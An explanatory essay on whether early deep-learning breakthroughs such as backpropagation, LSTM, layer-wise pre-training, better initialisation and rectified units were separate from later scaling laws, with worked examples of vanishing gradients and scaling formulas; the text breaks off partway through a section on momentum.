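# Were the early breakthroughs in deep learning separate from scaling laws?

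## What would it mean for the early breakthroughs to be separate from scaling laws?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Its progress falls into two stages. From the 1980s to the mid-2010s, researchers worked out how to train such networks at all, after long periods in which adding layers tended to make results worse. From about 2020, researchers measured how steadily a network's errors shrink as the network, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. They expressed these measurements as formulas called scaling laws, which companies used to choose the size of their next models.

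If the early breakthroughs were separate from scaling laws, the history of deep learning has two distinct stages, in which people first found methods that worked and then scaled them up. Whether the stages are really distinct matters for forecasting. If methods and size contribute independently, a forecaster can estimate each and combine the two. If the methods worked only because computers had become fast enough, or fast computers became useful only once the methods existed, then a shortage of one can hold up the other, and the trend in either is of little use by itself.

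### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple curve. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and its outputs become the next layer's inputs. A network's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly weights.

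The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

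Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Take a network with one weight, w, that predicts 2w when the right answer is 6, and let the loss be the squared error. At w = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A step of 0.1 times the slope moves w to 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.64. A step of 0.3 times the slope overshoots to 5.8, the loss rises to 31, and the next step raises it to 61. This multiplier is called the learning rate, and changing it alone can determine whether the same network learns from the same data or its loss keeps growing.

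Backpropagation finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight together, starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) popularized the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* and stressed that it creates useful new features, unlike earlier, simpler methods.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer, the network design behind current language models, a common estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by this estimate. Size, data and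 compute make up a model's scale.

This leaves many choices open, such as how to arrange the layers, which random weights to start from (the initialisation), how large each training step should be, and how to prepare the data. The recipe is the combination of these choices that makes a run succeed. Trainability is whether a given network can reach a good result at all, not how good it becomes when enlarged.

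### The form of a scaling law

Most scaling laws for compute have this shape:

L = L₀ + k·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, L₀ is a floor, k sets the height of the curve above the floor and b sets how fast the curve falls. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted formulas of this kind to models of images, video and mathematics problems. They call L₀ the irreducible loss, an estimate of the randomness in the data that no predictor could remove, and the remainder the reducible loss.

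Suppose, with invented numbers, that L₀ = 1.5, k = 1 and b = 0.1, and count compute in multiples of some small run.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21 per cent. The first tenfold rise cuts the total loss by only 8 per cent, because the floor stays the same. For a language model, a drop from 2.50 to 2.29 means the typical probability it gives the correct next token rises from about 8 to about 10 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly a thousand times the compute, and halving it again takes another thousandfold increase.

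Measured exponents are about this size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found b of about 0.05 for language, so using ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. They fitted no floor, since their models showed no sign of reaching one. Henighan and colleagues found exponents from about 0.10 to 0.19 for images, video and mathematics.

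The compute law also assumes that compute is divided well between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. With compute C = 6ND held fixed, a larger model shrinks the middle term but increases the last one, because it trains on less text. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above the floor then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). A worse split gives a higher loss than this law predicts. If α and β were both 0.2, the exponent b would be 0.1, and model size and text should each grow as the square root of compute.

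Nobody has settled why the curves take this form. One popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines, is that they come from power laws already in the data, such as word frequencies. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a solid theory first among their caveats, since without one it is hard to know when to trust an extrapolation.

### A law presupposes a recipe

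Each point on such a curve is a training run that worked. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption in a footnote. Ideally, the loss at a given model size and amount of data would be that of the best possible network with the best possible training. In practice, researchers measure one configuration, which they arrived at through earlier searching and tuning.

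A change in the training recipe can change the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute, and Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to find out why. Copying the main settings of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, on one web-text dataset, gave an exponent of 0.84, which means about seven times the parameters for ten times the compute. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero, lowered it to 0.60, because the smaller models had still been in warm-up, or barely out of it, at their best stopping point. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size gave 0.50, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, which means about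 three times the parameters for ten times the compute. The last-layer correction only changes how compute is counted, but the rest of the drop, about 0.2 of the total 0.34, comes from the recipe.

A poor enough recipe can hide the scaling law altogether. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings a person chooses, such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law appeared. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256.

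A fair objection is that the recipe may be a detail that stops mattering at scale. The same experiments show that tuning matters less as models grow, since the share of random settings that land close to the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that the shape of a transformer hardly matters at a fixed size, with a 6-layer network coming within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer one.

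I doubt it, partly because even a 3 per cent cut in loss takes about 1.8 times the compute when b is 0.05. More importantly, these comparisons all used a recipe that already worked. The 2020 runs used the 2017 transformer, the 2014 Adam training algorithm and a warm-up, and the larger models needed lower learning rates to avoid diverging. None of these experiments varied the recipe as widely as it had changed since the 1980s.

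### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on the image-recognition network AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, divides the field's recent history into an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025, and then a return to research, "just with big computers" (Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). On his account, people in the first period tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, persuaded everyone to scale up pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to invest. He says the age of scaling is ending because compute is already very large and pre-training will run out of data.

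The scheme describes what people focused on, which is a weaker claim than saying what caused the gains. Patel pointed out in the same conversation that experiments and leading models kept growing after AlexNet, throughout the age of research. Sutskever described pre-training as a particular recipe for scaling, so after 2020 companies were scaling up something that research had produced. The scheme also starts in 2012. Sutskever said that people in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small for them to convince anyone. By that account, a shortage of compute limited progress during a period of research.

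### Separate in time, in cause or in value

The weakest claim is that the breakthroughs were separate in time, with recipes coming first and scaling laws afterwards. The dates mostly support this, but in 1993 researchers were already studying how error falls with more data, and work on recipes continued after 2020, as the corrected warm-up shows.

The breakthroughs were separate in cause if the gains came from better methods and not from scale. Testing this requires results for both the old and the new method at both the old and the new scale, and all four are rarely available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old method misclassifies 26% of images at small scale and 25% at large scale, while a new method misclassifies 24% and 15%. If the method changes first, it accounts for 2 points of the improvement and scale for 9. If scale changes first, it accounts for 1 point and the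 method for 10. Eight of the eleven points come from the combination, so the improvement can't be divided between method and scale in a single way. If the new method had misclassified 16% at small scale, it would account for 10 of the 11 points in either order.

A method is separate in value if it helps as much at small scale as at large and can be discovered without large machines. The scaling formula makes the first condition exact. Suppose a new method needs a third of the compute at every size. Then k is multiplied by 3^(−b), b stays the same, and the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for the same result, is 3 everywhere. Now suppose the method instead raises b from 0.10 to 0.12, with the two curves meeting at one unit of compute. The gain is then C^0.2, or about 1.6 at ten units, 4 at a thousand and 16 at a million. Someone who tested this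 scale-dependent improvement only at one unit would see no benefit and might drop it.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a breakthrough improved the scaling exponent or only a constant factor, because the answer can depend on the training recipe. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a new network design had a better exponent than the baseline when it was trained with settings tuned for it. With the baseline's settings, it was better only by a constant factor.

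The benefit of a technique can also depend on scale even when discovering it does not require a large model. Lourie and colleagues studied an old dispute about whether a transformer should normalise (rescale) the numbers passing through it before or after each block of computation. Using small, thoroughly tuned models, they established that normalising before each block works better as models grow.

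### Timeline, 1986 to 2022

- **1986:** *Nature* publishes *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.
- **1993:** Corinna Cortes and colleagues study how a learning system's error falls as its training data grows.
- **2006:** Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues train deep networks one layer at a time before training them whole, a method known as layer-wise pre-training.
- **2012:** Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton win the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet.
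- **2015:** Kaiming He and colleagues add residual connections, which carry a signal past layers unchanged, and train networks of more than a hundred layers.
- **2017:** Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer, and Joel Hestness and colleagues report power laws linking error to the amount of data.
- **2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models in January, and Henighan and colleagues extend them to images, video and mathematics in October.
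- **2022:** Hoffmann and colleagues conclude from over 400 trained models that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

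## Why did networks with many layers fail to train?

Before 2006, adding layers to a neural network usually made its results worse. Bengio and LeCun (2007) wrote in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that most neural-network research had used a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) because people found networks with more than two or three layers hard to train. In slides from August 2006, LeCun asked whether researchers could run backpropagation with many layers and answered "NO!"

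An extra layer can copy its input almost exactly, so a deeper network can represent essentially anything a shallower one can, and a lack of representational power doesn't explain why deeper networks failed to train. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) separates three questions that are often confused: what a network can represent, whether a limited amount of data is enough to learn it, and whether any practical procedure can find the weights. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that even for a network of three simple units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known fast method works in every case. This worst-case result doesn't show how often training fails on ordinary problems. Explaining why it failed so often in deep networks requires following the learning signal back through the layers.

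### One factor for every layer

In most early networks, the curve inside each unit was the logistic sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any total s into a number between 0 and 1. Where the output is y, the slope is y(1 − y). The curve is steepest at s = 0, where the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At s = 5, the output is 0.993 and the slope is below 0.007.

Consider a chain with one unit in each layer. On its way down from the output, backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by that layer's slope and by the weight that connects it to the layer above:

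δ₁ = δ_L × (w₂·σ′(s₁)) × (w₃·σ′(s₂)) × … × (w_L·σ′(s_(L−1)))

Here δ_k is the error signal at layer k, s_k is the total input to that layer's unit, and w_k is the weight on the connection from the layer below. Suppose every weight is 1 and every unit is at the steepest point of the sigmoid, where the slope is 0.25. After ten layers the signal has shrunk to 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size. If the last layer's weight changes by 0.1 in one training step, the first layer's weight changes by roughly 0.0000001. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) does the same calculation and calls it the worst case for the sigmoid. With weights of 1 it is the best case, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25.

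*Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) showed why larger weights don't work well as a cure for vanishing gradients. A weight has to exceed 4 to offset a slope of 0.25, but large weights also produce large totals, which push the sigmoid onto its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the strong signals from nearby layers as much as the weak ones from distant layers. If the factors exceed 1, the signal explodes, and ten factors of 1.5 multiply it by 58.

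Real layers have many units, so the error reaches each early unit along many paths. The contributions have different signs and partly cancel. More units raise the expected size of the total, as Hochreiter noted, but they don't guarantee a larger signal.

### Hochreiter's thesis and recurrent networks

The first full account of the problem came from work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their state from each step into the next. Unrolled over 100 steps, a recurrent network is a 100-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so an input from 100 steps ago is 100 layers away from the answer it should influence.

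Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, investigated why such networks took so long to learn to remember. In his experiments, the units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22. The starting weights had an average size of 0.1, so each step back multiplied the error signal along any one path by about 0.022. Hochreiter concluded that the product of these factors rises or falls exponentially, that keeping it near 1 is very hard, and that the customary small starting weights make it tiny and so cause a long learning phase. He also observed that an error can travel a long way either by going round a loop many times or by crossing many layers of a network without loops, so the argument also applies to deep networks that don't process sequences.

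His 1998 article includes a toy task that comes close to separating the effect of design from that of size. Each training string ended with the same symbol it began with, and the network had to predict the last symbol. One gradient method solved the task in up to 78 per cent of trials when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. At a gap of 100 steps, backpropagation through the unrolled network, which had 10,404 weights, failed in every trial. Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed so that the error could flow back without shrinking, had 10,504 weights and succeeded every time. The older network failed despite receiving about a thousand times as much training as LSTM needed.

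Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found a deeper reason why training failed. They reduced memory to its simplest form, a single unit that feeds its output back into itself. If the feedback weight is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, so it can store one bit as a sign that small disturbances cannot flip. In their first experiment, the unit had to learn to set the bit from the first three inputs and hold it through noise until step 20. Over 18 runs for each setting, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. In another experiment, they started the weight at 1.25, which is already large enough to store the bit, so training only had to find the right opening inputs. Training still became extremely hard as the sequences grew longer.

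Their proof explains this as a trade-off between resisting noise and being easy to train by gradient descent. For a memory to resist noise, nearby states must move closer together at every step, so the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is smaller than 1 in size. The product of many such derivatives shrinks exponentially, so a recurrent network of this kind that protects the stored bit from noise also loses the learning signal.

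The trade-off applies less strictly to an ordinary layered network, which doesn't need to store a bit indefinitely and has separate weights in every layer, so researchers can choose starting weights that keep each factor close to 1.

### What the usual starting weights did

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), published nineteen years after Hochreiter's thesis, Glorot and Bengio investigated why ordinary layered networks that started from random weights trained poorly. Their argument concerns variance, which for signals centred on zero is the average squared size.

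Each unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. If the weights are independent and both the weights and the inputs average zero, the variance of the sum is n·Var[W] times the variance of the inputs. Glorot and Bengio assumed a curve that runs through zero with a slope of 1, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which has the same S-shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Close to zero, the curve is almost a straight line, so it leaves the variance almost unchanged. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the forward signal by about n·Var[W]. The same calculation holds for the error signal on its way back, except that n is the number of units in the layer above.

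The usual practice was to draw each weight evenly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. An even distribution has a variance of its width squared divided by 12, so

Var[W] = (2/√n)² / 12 = 1/(3n), and therefore n·Var[W] = 1/3.

Over five layers the variance falls to (1/3)⁵, or 1/243, of its original value, and the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of about 16. With the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, each layer multiplies the variance by at most 1/48, so the signal is at least about 16,000 times smaller after five layers.

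The width of the layers, n, cancels out. Under the usual rule, a network with ten times as many units in each layer loses just as much of its signal, and a network with more layers loses more. In this approximation, enlarging the network cannot make up for poor initial weights.

Keeping the forward signal steady requires Var[W] = 1/n_in, where n_in is the number of units in the layer below. Keeping the error signal steady requires Var[W] = 1/n_out, where n_out is the number in the layer above. Both conditions can hold only if the layers are equally wide, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

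Var[W] = 2/(n_in + n_out)

In practice this means drawing the starting weights uniformly at random between −√6/√(n_in + n_out) and +√6/√(n_in + n_out). Their hidden layers had 1,000 units each, so between two such layers the range widened from about ±0.032 to ±0.055, which made the starting weights about 1.7 times as large.

In measurements of real tanh networks, the average factor by which a layer stretched or shrank small changes in its input rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The linear theory predicts 0.58 and 1. The measured values are lower because tanh flattens away from zero.

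The deeper the network, the closer the factor has to be to 1. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) use χ for the average squared stretch per layer, so a network of L layers multiplies the squared signal by χ^L. If χ is 0.95, a five-layer network keeps 77 per cent of the squared signal and a 200-layer network keeps about 0.0035 per cent. They trained 200-layer tanh networks on small photographs and found that those whose starting weights preserved the length of nearly every signal learned orders of magnitude faster than the others. So neither great depth nor an S-shaped curve prevented training by itself, although they tested tanh-like curves and not the logistic sigmoid. How to choose weights for such units is still an open topic. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) proposes another rule, because signals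 in S-shaped units can still drift to zero or to the extremes as depth grows.

### A complication in the textbook story

In tanh networks with the usual starting weights, the slopes of the error with respect to the weights are small and about the same size in every layer when training starts. Each slope is the output of the unit below the weight multiplied by the error signal of the unit above it. The outputs shrink on the way up and the error signals shrink at the same rate on the way down, so their product stays about the same size from layer to layer. The usual summary of the vanishing gradient, that the early layers learn far more slowly than the late ones, is therefore wrong for these networks at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to see similar slopes across layers in their measurements until the variance formula explained them.

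During training, the slopes drifted apart, most of all with the usual starting weights, and became larger in the lower layers. A higher learning rate could in principle make up for slopes that were all small by the same factor, but when they differ, a single rate suits some layers and not others. Giving each weight its own learning rate improved the results, but they were still worse than with the corrected starting weights.

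Sigmoid networks fit the textbook explanation better. Their outputs centre on 0.5, so the forward signal doesn't fade as it moves up the layers and can't offset the fading of the error signal as it moves back down.

### Why the sigmoid network got stuck

A unit saturates when its total input is so large, positive or negative, that its output is on a flat end of the activation curve. The slope there is close to zero, so almost no error signal passes back through the unit to the layers below.

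Glorot and Bengio recorded each layer's outputs during training. In sigmoid networks, the last hidden layer's outputs fell to zero almost immediately, while those of the layers below it stayed above 0.5. In networks with four hidden layers, that layer began to recover only around epoch 100 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training), and the network still reached a worse solution than tanh networks did. With five, it never recovered during the training they ran.

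They suggested the following mechanism. At the start of training, the lower layers compute random features that have little to do with the right answer. The output layer can reduce the error by ignoring these features and relying on its biases, which are adjustable constants that it learns quickly. Gradient descent therefore pushes the last hidden layer's contribution towards zero, which it can do by pushing the outputs of its units to zero. For tanh, zero is the steepest point of the curve, so the error signal still gets through. The sigmoid is flat where its output is near zero, so the last hidden layer blocks the error signal that the lower layers need to learn useful features. Until those features become useful, nothing pushes the last hidden layer's outputs away from zero.

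One observation supports this hypothesis. Sigmoid networks that began with layer-wise pre-training, so that their lower layers already computed something informative, didn't saturate in this way. Tanh networks saturated differently, one layer at a time from the first hidden layer upwards, and Glorot and Bengio couldn't explain why.

### A test with unlimited data

To rule out too little data as a possible cause of poor results in deep networks, Glorot and Bengio built Shapeset-3×2, an artificial task for which they could generate unlimited images. Each 32 × 32 image contained one or two shapes, each a triangle, parallelogram or ellipse of random size, angle and position. The network had to name the shapes present, which gave nine possible answers.

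For each type of network, they chose the learning rate that gave the lowest error after 5 million updates of ten images each. For comparison, they also used three fixed datasets: MNIST (50,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (40,000 small colour photographs) and a reduced ImageNet (90,000 tiny grey images). Besides the sigmoid and tanh, they tried softsign, s/(1 + |s|), which is similar to tanh but flattens more gradually. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks with five hidden layers got wrong.

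| Unit and starting weights | Shapeset, unlimited | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, usual | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, corrected | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign, usual | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign, corrected | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |

Random guessing among nine equally common answers would be wrong 89 per cent of the time, so the sigmoid network had learned almost nothing from an unlimited supply of images. Replacing the sigmoid with tanh cut the error to 27.15 per cent, and multiplying the starting weights by about 1.7 cut it further to 15.60 per cent. Softsign did nearly as well without the larger starting weights, presumably because it saturates less. Every kind of network did best on this task with five hidden layers, except the sigmoid, which did best with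 four.

Data still mattered a great deal once the recipe worked, but its value depended on the recipe. The corrected tanh network got 50.47 per cent wrong with 100,000 images and 15.60 per cent wrong with unlimited images, an improvement of 35 points. Glorot and Bengio gave no figure for the sigmoid network on 100,000 images, but its error was presumably between the 82.61 per cent it got with unlimited images and the 89 per cent expected from guessing. More data would then have reduced its error by 6 points at most.

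The experiment is less conclusive about whether more compute would have helped. The four-layer sigmoid network eventually escaped saturation, so a five-layer one might have done so with much longer training. Some researchers later argued that slow computers had been the real obstacle.

On MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, the worst and best recipes differed by 0.57 percentage points, or 57 digits out of 10,000. Anyone who compared recipes only on MNIST could reasonably have concluded that the choice of unit and starting weights mattered little. Glorot and Bengio thought the artificial task exposed the problem because it was hard enough to cause serious saturation.

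Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet are much harder than MNIST, with error rates above 50 per cent, yet the sigmoid network trailed the corrected tanh network by only 4 and 2 points there. Those datasets were also small. With fewer than 100,000 images, a network's last layers can fit much of the training set even when the layers below have learned little, and the shortage of data then limits every network. Small datasets may therefore have hidden the fault as much as easy tasks did.

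### The convolutional exception

Convolutional networks were one family of deep networks that did train before 2006. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained them on images since 1989, and they commonly had five to seven layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights, so one set of weights detects the same feature everywhere in the image.

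Local connections and shared weights greatly reduce the number of parameters in the digit reader from LeCun's 2006 slides. The network takes a 32 × 32 image, and its first layer has six maps of 28 × 28 units, with each unit connected to a 5 × 5 patch. The units in each map share 25 weights and one bias, so the layer needs 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. A fully connected layer of the same size would need about 4.8 million. The whole network has 400,000 connections but only 60,000 parameters.

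Researchers hadn't settled on why this made training easier, but they had several ideas. A network with fewer parameters needs less data. Each shared weight in the first layer also receives error signals from 784 positions, so a weak signal at any one of them matters less. Researchers also conjectured that the credit or blame for an error doesn't spread too thinly when each unit has few inputs, though sparse connections placed at random didn't produce the same benefit. The pattern of connections also matters. Bengio and LeCun describe it as a broad prior, a built-in assumption that suits many visual tasks. The network starts out with the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears, so training begins much closer to a useful solution.

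But weight sharing doesn't remove the product of slopes. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that deep convolutional networks with sigmoid units still suffered from vanishing gradients. Weight sharing made about seven layers workable for images, but much deeper networks required further changes.

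## Which changes made deep networks trainable?

The changes that made deeper networks trainable came between 1997 (gated memory cells) and 2015 (residual connections). Most of them keep the error signal at a steady size as it travels back through the layers. Others leave the signal faint or uneven and change how the training algorithm uses it.

### Gated memory cells, 1997

Each trip around a recurrent unit's feedback loop multiplies the error signal by the slope of the unit's activation function and by its feedback weight. The signal keeps its size only if the product is exactly 1. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) guaranteed this by replacing the S-shaped activation function with a straight line of slope 1 and fixing the feedback weight at 1. Such a unit holds its value until new input changes it, and an error passes back through it unchanged over any number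 of steps.

On its own this unit learns badly, because its other weights have two incompatible jobs. An incoming weight has to let the important symbol in and keep out the irrelevant symbols that follow, so training pushes it in both directions. An outgoing weight has to pass the stored value on when the network needs it and hold it back at other times. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever enters or leaves the memory:

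s(t) = s(t−1) + in(t) × g(t)

y(t) = out(t) × h(s(t))

Here s is the stored value, g(t) is the new input after squashing, in(t) and out(t) are the two gates, h rescales the stored value and y is what the rest of the network receives. When the input gate is near 0, the stored value barely changes. Gradient descent adjusts the gates' own weights along with the others.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved in 1994 that recurrent networks face a trade-off between resisting noise and learning by gradient descent. The LSTM avoids this trade-off because its input gate keeps noise out, so its cell doesn't have to pull nearby states together.

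In the hardest test of delay, the network received a symbol near the start of a sequence, then at least 1,000 random distractor symbols, and then had to output the earlier symbol. An LSTM with 6,064 weights learned this after 49,000 sequences on average. An LSTM with 364 weights needed 30,000 sequences for a gap of 50 steps, so a gap twenty times as long took only 1.6 times as many. Learning was slower when the same distractors recurred more often. With 50 different distractor symbols instead of 1,000, it took 203,000 sequences at the longer gap.

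Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that some of the field's benchmarks were too easy. They repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training sequence correctly. This solved several published long-delay tasks faster than the algorithms designed for them, and it also beat LSTM on a task from the 1994 study. Good weights for those tasks were evidently common enough to find by chance, and gradient descent failed because the signal pointing towards them was too weak. Guessing stops working once a task needs many weights or very precise ones.

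### Layer-wise pre-training, 2006

LSTM dealt with long sequences, but ordinary layered networks still trained poorly. The first widely noticed remedy avoided the long path back through the layers by training one layer at a time. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, applied it to the MNIST digits with three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, about 1.7 million weights in all. Their procedure had four steps:

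1. Treat the pixels and the first hidden layer as a small model of their own, a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose connections work in both directions and whose units switch on at random with probabilities set by their inputs.
2. Show it an image, let the hidden units respond, and reconstruct the image from their response. Raise each weight according to how often the two units it joins are on together for the real image, and lower it according to how often they are on together for the reconstruction.
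3. Freeze these weights, convert every image into the hidden layer's response, and train the next layer on those responses in the same way.
4. When every layer has sensible weights, adjust them all together.

In the first three steps, each correction crosses at most one layer of weights, so no long product of slopes shrinks it. Hinton and colleagues used a variant of the older wake-sleep algorithm for the fourth step. Later users of layer-wise pre-training mostly finished with ordinary gradient descent.

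The network got 2.49 per cent of the test digits wrong after the layer-by-layer stage and 1.39 per cent after joint adjustment. Further training on all 60,000 images brought the error to 1.25 per cent. The best comparable networks trained by backpropagation got 1.51 and 1.53 per cent wrong, or about 26 more digits in every 10,000. Those networks had only one or two hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't show how the same deep network would have done from random starting weights. The belief that pre-training was necessary rested more on repeated experience than on this comparison. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) wrote that gradient-based training from random weights appeared to often get stuck in poor solutions.

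Hinton and colleagues also gave a reason for layer-wise pre-training that is unrelated to vanishing gradients. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels supply about 200,000 bits to determine 1.7 million weights. A 784-pixel image carries far more, and a model that learns to generate images can use all of it. Layer-wise pre-training was thus partly a way to make up for a shortage of labelled data.

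The layer-by-layer stage took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor, and training took about a week in total. Another six weeks of training at a very low learning rate gained almost nothing, with the error staying between 1.12 and 1.31 per cent.

### Hessian-free optimisation, 2010

Four years later, Martens (2010) trained deep networks without pre-training by using a different algorithm, Hessian-free optimization. *Deep Learning via Hessian-free Optimization* reports that gradient descent usually gets slower as depth increases, until learning crawls or seems to stop and the network fits even its training data badly. Martens suggested that unequal curvature might be part of the reason.

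Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The loss 50a² + 0.005b², for example, has two weights, with a curvature of 100 along a and 0.01 along b. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes a overshoot its best value by more at every step. At a rate of 0.01, a reaches its best value in one step, while b shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per step and needs about 6,900 steps to halve. An algorithm that divides each slope by the curvature in that direction would reach the bottom in one step.

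The Hessian records a network's full curvature in a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a network with 2.8 million weights, the table would have about 8 trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids building it by computing only its product with a chosen direction, which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. The method combines dozens of these products to find one good step.

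Martens tested the method on autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The MNIST version goes from 784 pixels through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units to 30, then back out through the same sizes. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had used these tasks in 2006 to demonstrate layer-wise pre-training, and Martens got better results without it. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) gives his squared training error on MNIST as 1.40. An improved version of the method later reached 0.69.

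This showed that deep networks could be trained without pre-training, but it left open whether they needed an elaborate optimiser instead.

### Rectified linear units, 2010–2011

A rectified linear unit outputs its total input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0. Vinod Nair and Hinton used these units in restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010, and Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio used them in deep networks in 2011. Along any path through active units, the slopes multiply to 1 regardless of the path's length, so only the weights can shrink or enlarge the signal. Paths through inactive units carry no signal, so some later variants use a small slope for negative inputs.

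*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) directly compares rectified and sigmoid units in a version of Inception, a convolutional network with 13.6 million parameters, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The network reached 72.2 per cent accuracy with rectified units but never did better than chance, one in a thousand, with sigmoid units.

The network, the 1.2 million photographs and the distributed computing system were otherwise the same, so neither a large dataset nor plentiful compute made up for the wrong unit. But Ioffe and Szegedy mention the sigmoid run only briefly and don't say whether they retuned the learning rate or the starting weights for it. Glorot and Bengio's results with tanh suggest that a sigmoid network might have trained with a more careful setup.

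### Better starting weights and momentum, 2013

Sutskever and colleagues returned to the autoencoder tasks with ordinary sigmoid units, random starting weights and a technique that Boris Polyak had published in 1964. Momentum gives each weight a velocity, which accumulates past slopes:

v ← μv − ε × slope

w ← w + v

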